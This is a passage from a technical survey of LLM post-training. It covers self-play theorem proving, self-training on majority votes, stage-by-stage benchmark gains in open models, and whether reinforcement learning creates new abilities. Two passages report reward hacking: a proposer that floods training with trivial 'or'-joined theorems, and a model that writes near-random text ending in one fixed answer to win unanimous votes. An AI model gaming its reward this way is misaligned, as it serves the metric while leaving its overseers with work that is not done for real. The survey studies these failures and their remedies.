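*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. In each round, the proposer takes a theorem that the solver has never proved and writes an easier, related one. The solver attempts the new theorem eight times, and Lean checks each attempt. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores the problem from 0 to 1 for relevance and clarity, and this score multiplies the reward.

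Here is part of a possible batch in which the easiest 30% of problems are those with seven or eight successes. The solver trains only on its correct proofs of problems it solves at most half the time.

| Successful attempts out of 8 | Difficulty reward | Guide's score | Proposer's reward | Solver trains on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.2 | 0.175 | yes |
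| 2 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.675 | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | yes |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | no |
| 8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | no |

Leaving aside the guide and the 30% rule, a problem that the solver has a chance p of solving earns the proposer an average of

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

The proposer's expected reward is highest, at 0.65, when the solver's chance of success, p, is about 26%. A problem with a 2% chance earns only 0.13, because all eight attempts usually fail, and one with a 90% chance earns 0.10. Problems of medium difficulty earn the most because they are the ones the solver can learn from. If training raises the solver's chance on a problem from 26% to 80%, the reward for similar problems falls from 0.65 to 0.20, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

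A problem of the right difficulty can still be useless. When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the proposer learned to write long theorems that joined many statements with "or". Their share of the problems rose from under 10% to more than 80%. The solver had more problems to train on but made slower progress on the original theorems. When the proposer also wasn't given the unsolved theorems, self-play was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

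Freezing the proposer prevents this kind of collapse, but the solver soon masters the problems that a frozen proposer tends to write. The solver can also lose variety. With one common training method, it came to solve each problem either always or never, so the proposer had no reward to learn from.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) discards duplicate problems and draws 20% of each training set from earlier rounds to guard against narrowing. These steps help reduce repetition, but a proposer can still write many different problems that are all useless.

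With the guide, the method reached a fitted ceiling of 67.1% of the 3,323 theorems, compared with 65.5% without it. This difference is small, since refitting the curve to parts of the data moved the ceiling by 1.1%. The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was clearer, as the ceiling was 7% higher. The run was long for this kind of research, at over 6 billion tokens, and included about as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, though the model was far smaller.

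After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. The comparison favors the small model because it had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on the successful ones, while the large model had four attempts and did not train on them. Better evidence for self-play is that it solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, although it made twice as many attempts.

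### When the model's own vote is the reward

Without a checker, a model can be trained using the most common of its own answers as the standard. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered each maths problem 32 times. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. People supplied the problems, but the rewards depended on the model's own answers, which changed as it trained.

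At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers, and it roughly doubled the base model's accuracy on three competitions. On the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which guarantees a unanimous vote.

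Even before this collapse, voting can reinforce mistakes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and gives various other answers otherwise. The vote will usually go to that wrong answer, and training will make the model give it more often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under an idealised version of this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer goes to 1 whether or not it is correct. Voting helps as long as the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one.

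Rewarding confidence can do more damage than rewarding agreement. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after maths training collapsed, models trained on votes did about as well as before on coding and general knowledge, while models trained on their own confidence got worse at those too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested both rewards on several small models. Only one, already specialised in mathematics, stayed stable under voting, and even that one collapsed after about 200 steps when trained on confidence.

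Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding out 1% of the training problems was enough.
- They took the votes once, from the original model, and kept them fixed. Training was stable and about as effective, but the labels could no longer improve with the model.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse well past the point where it had occurred before, and the model did about as well as one trained on true answers to all the problems.

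Only the first remedy needs correct answers from outside, since the model's own votes can identify the easy problems. But the other two limit what the model can learn, one by holding its judgements fixed and the other by keeping it away from problems it finds hard. A code interpreter or a proof checker avoids this trade-off because it stays reliable as the problems get harder. Documents are a weaker check, since a proposer can misread them or write an ambiguous question. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the question of when training without labels works is still unsettled.

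### How much current models owe to self-play

Judging by public evidence, self-play accounts for very little of the ability of today's leading models. Neither DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training nor Olmo 3's published recipe depends on it. Most of the self-play experiments used models of 4 to 13 billion parameters, and the model that had already learned to reason well gained the least.

The closest example from a leading laboratory is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system. According to Bailey and colleagues, a fixed Gemini model writes variations of the problem AlphaProof is trying to solve, and AlphaProof trains on them. Because the Gemini model is fixed, the problems don't adapt to the solver as they do in full self-play. Training on a model's judgements is more common, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, but there the judge does not improve along with the policy.

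Self-play could have a larger role in closed models, but their developers disclose too little about training to tell. It would be most useful to them in mathematics and programming, where proof checkers and tests can check the model's answers and where collected problems are becoming too easy for the best models.

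## What each stage adds in models with published recipes

A few open developers release a version of their model from each stage and score every version on the same tests. Some also apply the same recipe to a small and a large base model, which lets readers compare the gain from a stage with the gain from a larger model.

### Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages: SFT on about 939,000 examples, DPO on about 354,000 pairs, and RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Some of the DPO pairs included answers from the SFT model.

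In the table, PopQA tests recall of little-known facts. HumanEval+ asks for short Python functions and gives the model ten attempts at each.

| Test | 8B: SFT | + DPO | + RLVR | 70B: SFT | + DPO | + RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
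| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

Most of the improvement after SFT came from DPO. It raised chat preference scores by more than 20 points at both model sizes and mathematics scores by about 10, which is surprising for a method usually associated with tone and helpfulness. It did not improve factual recall, and it made the models less safe.

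RLVR added a few points on the kinds of tasks it was trained on and almost nothing elsewhere. The gain was larger for the 405-billion-parameter model, where DPO had lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9 and RLVR raised it to 67.3.

### Olmo 3

A year later, the same institute used the same three stages for Olmo 3, but it trained the "Think" version to reason at length before answering. SFT used about 2.3 million examples, mostly reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model. DPO used 200,000 pairs and RLVR about 105,000 prompts, including some open-ended requests for which a language model scored the answers. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage. IFBench, like IFEval, tests whether a model follows precise instructions, but it uses types of instructions that are less common in training data.

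| Test | Base | SFT | + DPO | + RLVR | + longer RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 76.2 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | – | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| MATH | 43.8 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | – | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | – | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
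| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | – | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

SFT made by far the largest difference in mathematics, raising the MATH score from 43.8 to 95.6. Part of this gain comes from the model learning to write much longer answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe with eight stages, also treats SFT as the stage that brings out much of a model's capability, which reinforcement learning then builds on.

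The base model had already improved a lot in mid-training, which raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on a group of maths tests from 23.5 to 59.8. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 48.4 before its own mid-training, so better data improved results on these tests more than making the model over four times as large. The smaller model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose much less, from 62.3 to 66.9, still below the larger model's 71.7 before mid-training.

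DPO can help where further imitation does not. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT of a 7-billion-parameter model on answers from Qwen3 32B, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO raised the average to 72.9 when they used the same answers as the preferred half of each pair and answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected half. They argue that the answers were no longer good enough to copy, but the contrast between good and bad reasoning was still informative. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another open model, where SFT raised the score on AIME 2026 from 47 to 53 and preference training raised it to 70.

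RLVR helped most with precise instruction following. But it reversed DPO's gain in chat preference, and after the longer run the AlpacaEval score had fallen back to its level after SFT.

Olmo 3 also has an "Instruct" version, built on the same base, that answers without a separate passage of thinking. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 8.2 on AIME 2025 after SFT, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after RLVR. RLVR added about 35 points to its score, compared with 2 for the Think version, or 7 with the longer run. The Think model had less to gain because its SFT examples had already taught it to reason at length. The Instruct model had also been through that SFT, but further SFT then taught it to answer briefly, and some of its later gain may come from reasoning at length again.

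### Apertus 1.5

The best recent case is Apertus 1.5, from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives results for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its recipe puts RLVR before DPO, the reverse of the order in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

The 8-billion-parameter model went through SFT on about 159 billion tokens, most of them image data, and then a shorter round on long documents. RLVR covered about a million attempts. For online DPO, the model wrote 12 answers to each of about 243,000 prompts, and another model picked the most and least helpful. In the last stage, SDPO, a judge commented on each answer in light of a published charter of values. SDPO then trained the model towards the probabilities it would give if it could see those comments.

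| Test | Base | SFT | + RLVR | + DPO | + SDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 62.9 | 65.8 | 66.6 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| GSM8K | 66.2 | 77.0 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 |
| MATH | – | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 |
| HumanEval | 81.8 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| IFEval | – | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| AlpacaEval | – | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 |

DPO again produced the largest overall gain, even though it came after RLVR. It raised the MATH score by 4.9 points, slightly more than RLVR had. Its position in the other two recipes therefore can't fully explain its large gains there.

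MMLU scores probably rose during DPO because models do better on this test when they write out more of their reasoning. The rise is unlikely to reflect new facts, since the model was learning from its own answers. When RLVR cut the 70-billion-parameter version's average answer in chat tests from 367 tokens to 253, its MMLU score fell from 75.1 to 72.0. The first part of its DPO training lengthened the answers to 495 tokens, and by the end of DPO its MMLU score was 77.2.

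Coding ability in Apertus 1.5 was mostly in place before post-training. Training started from the 1.0 base models, and another 4 trillion tokens of pre-training raised the smaller model's HumanEval score from 48.6 to 81.8. The 1.0 model with 70 billion parameters had scored 55.9.

Xu and colleagues also set aside six benchmarks that they never looked at while choosing between versions. The stages after SFT raised the smaller model's average by 3.5 points on these six and by 7.7 on the benchmarks that guided development. The larger model gained 3.2 and 9.0 points. Some of the difference may come from tuning the recipe to the development benchmarks, but the six also include no tests of chat or instruction following, where post-training helps most.

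### A later stage or a larger base model

In the next table, "later stages" is the smaller model's gain from all stages after SFT. "Larger base" is the gain from switching to the larger base model but still stopping after SFT. The switch is from 8 to 70 billion parameters for Tülu 3 and Apertus 1.5, and from 7 to 32 billion for Olmo 3 Think.

| Skill | Tülu 3: later stages | Tülu 3: larger base | Olmo 3: later stages | Olmo 3: larger base | Apertus 1.5: later stages | Apertus 1.5: larger base |
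| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | +2.3 | +13.0 | +2.9 | +10.4 | +4.8 | +9.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH, or AIME 2025 for Olmo 3) | +12.2 | +22.2 | +7.0 | +8.6 | +6.2 | +2.8 |
| Coding (HumanEval+, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval) | −2.2 | +5.9 | +7.4 | +8.0 | +0.2 | +4.3 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | +9.6 | +9.3 | +10.3 | +6.0 | +9.8 | +3.3 |
| Chat preference (AlpacaEval) | +22.1 | +13.9 | +8.2 | +25.2 | +22.7 | +2.6 |

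These figures can be turned into compute-equivalent gains. Meta trained both Llama models on about the same amount of text, so the larger one took roughly 70/8, or 8.75, times the compute. For MATH, the later stages of Tülu 3 were therefore worth

8.75^(12.2/22.2) ≈ 3.3

times the pre-training compute. On MMLU they were worth only about 1.5 times. Olmo 3's larger base took a little over four times the compute of the smaller one, which gives nearly the same answers: about 3.3 for AIME 2025 and 1.5 for MMLU.

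In Tülu 3, the stages after SFT improved chat preference more than a 50-fold increase in model size did. The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 34.5 on AlpacaEval, while the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 30.4 after SFT alone. In Olmo 3, the larger base model added three times as many points as the later stages. Olmo 3's SFT examples came from strong reasoning models, and the larger model may have learned more from them. Whether later stages or a larger base model improve chat preference more therefore depends heavily on the recipe.

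The larger Apertus model had only half as much additional pre-training text as the smaller one, which may be why the increase in size improved mathematics so little. As with PaLM, the larger model's weakness makes post-training look more effective by comparison.

On MATH, DPO and RLVR added 12.2 points to the smallest Tülu 3 model and 9.3 to the 70-billion-parameter one. The 70-billion-parameter model then scored 63.0, close to the 63.4 of the 405-billion-parameter model after SFT, so the two stages raised its score about as much as a nearly sixfold increase in parameters did.

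None of this includes the gain from SFT itself. Ettinger and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model scored 81.2 on GSM8K and 40.2 on MATH. The finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 87.6 and 43.7, though with different prompts. On these two tests, all of post-training together raised scores more than a nearly ninefold increase in size did.

Olmo 3's longer RLVR run took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, which is 12% of the roughly 977,000 used for the main pre-training run. It added 5.6 points on AIME 2025. Before this extra run, the finished 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 7.9 points higher on the same test than the 7-billion-parameter one, but had used more than four times the pre-training compute. On MMLU, the extra RLVR added 1.0 point, while the larger model scored 7.6 points higher than the smaller one. The extra reinforcement learning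 thus improved competition mathematics with relatively little compute but did little for general knowledge.

### Why the gains are hard to separate

The gain credited to a stage depends on its place in the order. Xu and colleagues trained the same SFT model, which scored 80.2 on IFEval, in different ways. RLVR alone raised the score to 85.8 and online DPO alone to 86.1. Doing both gave 89.6, less than the 91.7 expected if the two gains added up. DPO therefore added 5.9 points when it came first and 3.8 when it came second. In a similar experiment with the smaller Olmo 3, RLVR raised the average by 1.8 points straight after SFT and by 1.4 after DPO.

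*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of stages for this reason. Few developers of large models can afford to do the same. The problem may also get worse. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes a move in 2026 towards training many specialist models and merging them, which leaves no single sequence of stages to compare.

The measured gain from base model to SFT is the least certain, because the two models usually get different prompts. For example, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gave the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 base models three example answers before each request. Even for a finished model, test settings can affect the score more than a whole stage of training. The smaller Apertus 1.5 scored 85.5 on HumanEval in the comparison of stages and 68.8 in a separate comparison with other developers' models.

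Stronger models also contributed to nearly every stage. For Tülu 3's SFT data, GPT-4o wrote maths solutions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python programs. For Apertus 1.5, several larger open models supplied reasoning and one of Alibaba's Qwen models chose the preference pairs. Some of the gains therefore come from the training other developers gave those models. Distillation from another company's model is not essential, though. Microsoft AI (2026) reports 97.0% on AIME 2025 for MAI-Thinking-1, which it trained without any. But that model has a trillion parameters, with 35 billion active for each token, and a developer with a much smaller base model may get less from reinforcement learning alone.

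## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring out existing ones?

RLVR raised the larger Olmo 3 Instruct model's score on AIME 2025 from 23.3 to 57.9. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may already have solved them occasionally and learned to do so more often. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, the second explanation holds for post-training in general. Since 2025 the debate has mostly been about reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

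### Making the question testable

Strictly speaking, RLVR only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already have written, as RLHF does. Researchers can test whether RLVR creates new abilities once they set a limit on the number of tries, such as 1,000.

The reweighting claim is that the base model can solve everything the trained model solves if it gets 1,000 tries, so training should raise pass@1 but barely change pass@1,000. The creation claim is that training lets a model solve problems that the base model fails all 1,000 times. These must be problems the model didn't see in training, because otherwise it could have memorised the answers.

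A model that fails a problem in all 128 attempts could still have a success rate of about 2%, so repeated failure doesn't prove that it can't solve the problem.

### The argument from many tries

The best-known case for reweighting comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their argument has four premises:

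1. Models trained with RLVR beat their base models at pass@1.
2. As the number of tries grows, the base models catch up and then overtake them.
3. If a model solves a problem in at least one of many tries, the problem is within its ability.
4. The trained models' solutions resemble ones that the base models were already likely to write.

They conclude that current RLVR methods make models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but somewhat narrow the range of problems they can solve.

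The mathematics tests compared models trained by GRPO with their base models: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They covered six problem sets, mostly with 128 or 1,024 tries per problem. The base models overtook the trained ones when k, the number of tries, reached the tens or hundreds. On a problem set from Google's Minerva project, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The base models did this without solved examples in the prompt, though such examples would normally have helped them. Tests on code and on questions about images showed the same pattern.

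The trained models solved almost no problems that the models they started from had not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a group of 51 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it started from had solved 19 of those 20.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it along the way.

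| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Pass@1 on new problems nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by 5 points. But most of that fall came after step 150, when accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on new ones, which looks like overfitting to a small set of problems. At step 150, pass@256 was within about a point of the base model's on all three sets, and another algorithm, Reinforce++, left it slightly higher on all three. So there is stronger evidence that this training hardly widened the range of problems the model could solve than that it narrowed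 that range.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found much the same with newer models. On 120 AIME problems, a version of Qwen3 4B trained with GRPO solved 19.8% with one try per problem, and its base model solved 10.3%. With 128 tries the figures were 57.1% and 52.5%, and with 256 they were nearly equal, at 61.4% and 61.6%.

### What many tries can and cannot show

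Some of the base models' successes after many tries could be luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find it within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, it had one for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge. Lucky guesses also can't explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test. Luck is probably not the main explanation, although these checks cover few problems.

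A more serious objection is that pass@k can count a problem as solvable when the model almost never solves it, because a checker picks out the rare correct answer. If a model is right once in 100,000 tries and each try takes 10,000 tokens, a user would need about a billion tokens to get one correct answer, and some way of recognising it. Training that made the model right every time would create a new ability for any practical purpose, even though it had only changed a probability. This objection is weaker against Yue and colleagues' own results, because their base models caught up with the trained models within tens or hundreds of tries.

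They have weaker evidence that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions. They sampled 16 answers to each of two AIME problems and found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. But perplexity averages over tokens, so a few very unlikely ones barely change it. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives each one a probability of 80%, for a perplexity of 1.25. If ten decisive tokens had a probability of only 1% instead, perplexity would rise to just 1.31, but the answer would be about 10^19 times less likely.

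The length of training may also matter. Yue and colleagues' runs lasted up to 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and they leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged training extended what a model could solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's evidence comes from tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles about two-dimensional shapes made of letters. ProRL's training data were large and mixed, so it is hard to tell what produced the improvement.

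### Getting the gain without training

If reinforcement learning only reweights a model's answers, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same thing. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the probability of every whole answer to a power (4 in their main experiments) and rescales the results. Answers that were already likely become much more likely.

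The usual way to make a model favour likely text is to lower its temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, so the two methods can favour different answers. Suppose a model begins a solution with "Factor" 40% of the time and always continues the same way. The other 60% of the time, it begins with "Expand", followed by one of three continuations, and each of these complete answers has a probability of 20%. Squaring the probabilities of the first word gives 0.16 for "Factor" and 0.36 for "Expand", so the model will choose "Expand" 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives 0.16 for "Factor" and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for "Expand", so it will choose "Factor" 57% of the time. Power sampling favours a first step that leads to one likely continuation over one that leads to several less likely ones.

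Nobody can calculate the power distribution exactly for long answers, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. A program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability under the base model. The program repeats this ten times before the model writes the next block. The table compares the results with GRPO training on maths problems.

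| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, HumanEval (coding) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HumanEval (coding) | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

In maths, power sampling recovered about 86% of the gain from GRPO without any training, and in coding it did better than GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone produced more than half of the maths gain, so comparisons that sample the base model at its ordinary temperature exaggerate what training adds. Power sampling also kept the base model's advantage at large k. It used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, although *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

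The result has not held up on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling at a moderately low temperature on AIME, while GRPO nearly doubled the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain for three pairs of models. The sampler may be part of the problem, because the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Still, AIME answers that are likely under the base model are evidently not always good.

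Zhang and colleagues then ran the base model and the trained model side by side. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but the combination recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. Starting every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% on its own. However, a fixed rule that made the base model write "Wait" at certain points cut its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, so the benefit does not come from such words alone.

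These results suggest that the base model can already carry out most of the steps in a solution, and that reinforcement learning improves its choices at a few points. With 256 tries, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, about 6 points more than either model, though its lead over the base model is within the margin of error. One likely reason it beat the trained model is that its answers varied more. In 16 answers to the same problem, the base model used an average of 15.6 different openings, the combination 9.7 and the trained model 3.2. A trained model's own pass@256 can therefore understate how useful its new choices are.

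### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also supports reweighting. It found that Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so any improvement must draw on abilities the model already had.

Clay and colleagues reproduced the effect of random rewards and found that it depends on the prompts. Training Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards on 100 maths problems improved its maths scores, but training it the same way on 10,000 varied requests from real users barely changed its score on one maths benchmark and lowered it on another. They argue that the model samples its most likely answers most often, so those answers collect the most reward by chance. On a narrow set of problems, this makes the model more certain of what it already tended to say, which helps if that was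 usually right. On a broad set, random rewards reinforce every kind of behaviour, and the model's output becomes more random.

Olmo 3, by contrast, got worse with random rewards. It scored 86% on GSM8K after SFT, but 400 steps of training with random rewards on 100 maths problems cut this to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction following fell by only 2 or 3 points. When the training used a broad set of prompts instead, all three scores collapsed.

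This explanation is incomplete. Olmo 3's most likely answers to GSM8K problems were mostly correct, so greater certainty should not have hurt it so badly. Frequent answers also receive the most below-average rewards, which should cancel the effect if the algorithm compares each reward with the group's mean. Clipping could still push the model consistently toward tokens that are already likely. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the upper bound, while clipping removes the incentive to raise a 1% token above 1.2%.

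Experiments on Qwen models need careful interpretation. Yue and colleagues, like Karan and Du, relied mainly on the Qwen2.5 family, where reweighting may account for more of the gain than in models with less mathematics in their earlier training.

### Learning to combine skills

Experiments with invented tasks offer better control, because researchers know what the model has practised. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model to apply individual functions to strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for combining them. For example, one function might repeat a string and another might reverse it, so applying both to "cat" gives "catcat" and then "tactac".

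The model learned to handle combinations of functions it had never seen, including chains of more than two, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. Yuan and colleagues argue that the case for reweighting holds only on tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@k, so training has little to add.

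The results depend heavily on which tasks the model practices. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning on the separate functions improved those skills but did not teach the model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but usually failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills does not reliably improve performance on combined tasks.

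When training problems require a model to combine skills, the benefit can extend to real mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of maths problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than it had trained on and expressions with new structures, though some lopsided expressions remained difficult.

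Two studies found that reinforcement learning was ineffective without earlier SFT on combined tasks. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model that already knew the separate steps to solve chains of three to five algebra problems if its SFT data had included some chains of two, but brought no improvement otherwise. The paper describes this result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues'. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested chains of four string functions. Accuracy stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning. A round of SFT on combinations raised it to between 40% and 48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 50% and 61%.

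The length of the chains could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model that has never practised combining steps gets each step of a chain right 10% of the time. It will complete a two-step chain in 1% of its attempts and a four-step chain in 0.01%. If reinforcement learning uses 16 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt will earn a reward on 15% of the two-step problems, but on only about 1 in 600 of the four-step ones.

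### Partial credit

Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by turning *Manufactoria*, a 2010 Flash game about sorting robots by their coloured tapes, into a small programming language that no model could have seen in training. One group of problems asks for a program that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence of colours. Qwen3 4B, already instruction-tuned, failed all 100 test problems in this group with 128 tries at each. Since it never succeeded in 12,800 tries, its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

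Rewarding only programs that passed every test taught the model nothing. The researchers then rewarded it for the share of tests each program passed. The model improved at first but soon levelled off, with under 1% of its programs fully correct. Continuing from that model, they went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. Almost nothing changed for about 450 more steps, but then accuracy jumped, and the final model solved the whole test set.

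This is the clearest case of a model learning to do something it could not do in practice before. But on a harder group of Manufactoria problems, the method raised partial credit only slightly, and the model still solved none of them completely.

In a second experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, up from almost none. The models in *OMEGA* did worse at combining skills, perhaps because joining two pieces of code often takes no new idea. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as perfectly periodic motion.

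Clay and colleagues also say that partial rewards taught almost entirely new behaviour. In their maths experiment, Qwen2.5 7B initially solved one AIME problem 3.9% of the time. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10.2%, and training with credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%.

The improvement is impressive, but by Yue and colleagues' standard the model could already solve the problem, because a success rate of 3.9% gives a pass@64 of about 92%. The researchers also trained and tested it on that one problem. In the film-quotation task, the model that learned from partial credit went from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. After the researchers used training to suppress the correct maths answer to 0%, partial credit taught the model many of the intermediate steps but never the final answer. Sun and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence for the claim than Clay and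 colleagues' own.

### The coverage principle

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the starting point matters so much because pre-training must give good answers enough probability for post-training methods to find them. Loss alone can be a poor measure of this because it is an average.

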